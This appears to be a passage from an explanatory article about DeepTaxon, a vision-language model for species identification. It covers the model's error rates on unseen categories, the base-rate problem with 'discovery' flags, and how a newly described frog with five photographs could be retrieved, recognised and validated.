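| Photographs | Probability threshold | LVLM before training | DeepTaxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 9.2 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Dogs | 33.1 | 33.7 | 42.9 |
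| Flowers | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.4 |
| Food | 74.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Cars | 77.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Aircraft | 92.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 |

DeepTaxon gave a wrong name to about 84% of the butterfly photographs. Butterflies are the case that matters to a biologist, since it is easy to notice that a car isn't a plant or an animal. The result for dogs is less certain because it comes from 175 photographs in three classes.

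False alarms are also a problem. In the main iNaturalist test, all 10,000 species were in the pool, but for 20.2% of the photographs the right species was not among the 16 candidates. A model that had learned its task perfectly would answer "Discovery" for all of these.

Suppose a website receives 10,000 photographs, ten of which show species missing from the pool. Even this perfect model would flag about 2,000 photographs of known species along with those ten, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. A "discovery" is better understood as a reason to search more widely or ask an expert.

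### A new species with five photographs

Suppose zoologists describe a new frog after a model's training has ended, and publish five labelled photographs. Unlike a common relative, the frog has orange spots on its thighs. A hiker later photographs one of these frogs and wants to know its name.

The first obstacle is the search. The new frog has five photographs in the pool, while the other species have about 40 each and so more chances of a close match. As a rough model, suppose that each photograph independently has a 4% chance of getting its species onto the list of 16. The chance that at least one succeeds is

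1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 80% with 40 photographs, and 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18% with five.

The first figure matches DeepTaxon's test. The second is probably too low, because photographs of one species resemble each other and a query that matches one will often match the rest. Still, a species with few photographs is less likely to appear on the list, and the model can't name a species that isn't there.

The hiker can avoid most of this problem by considering fewer species. If only six frogs of this genus live in the area, five photographs of each make a prompt of 30 images, or about 17,000 tokens at the image size Jindal and colleagues used. The new frog is then certain to be among the candidates, provided that the hiker knows the genus and the list of local species is complete.

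The model's vision encoder must also capture the difference. If it turns the spotted and the plain thigh into nearly the same vector, more photographs won't help. The choice of encoder affects even the search for candidates. With the smallest encoder that Wang and colleagues tested, the right species was among the 16 candidates for 59.6% of the iNaturalist photographs, compared with 79.8% with the largest.

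If the encoder does keep the spots, a sentence from the zoologists' description could direct the model's attention to the thighs. But if the hiker photographed the frog from above with its legs folded, the right answer is that the picture doesn't show enough to identify the frog.

The zoologists can check the system before anyone relies on it by holding out each of the five photographs in turn and asking the model to name the frog, with the other four as examples. Even five right answers would be weak evidence, because a system with a true accuracy of 55% would get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The evidence would be weaker still if several photographs show the same frog. The zoologists would also need to test photographs of the common relative, since a model that gave every frog the new name would pass the first test.

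Some labels in the pool may also be wrong, because people may have spent years uploading photographs of the new frog under the relative's name. If the pool contains ten such photographs and the five correct ones, and all are equally likely to be the closest match, the nearest picture of the new frog will have the wrong name two times out of three. Someone who can recognise the species has to find and relabel those pictures, and only a handful of people may be able to recognise a newly described frog.
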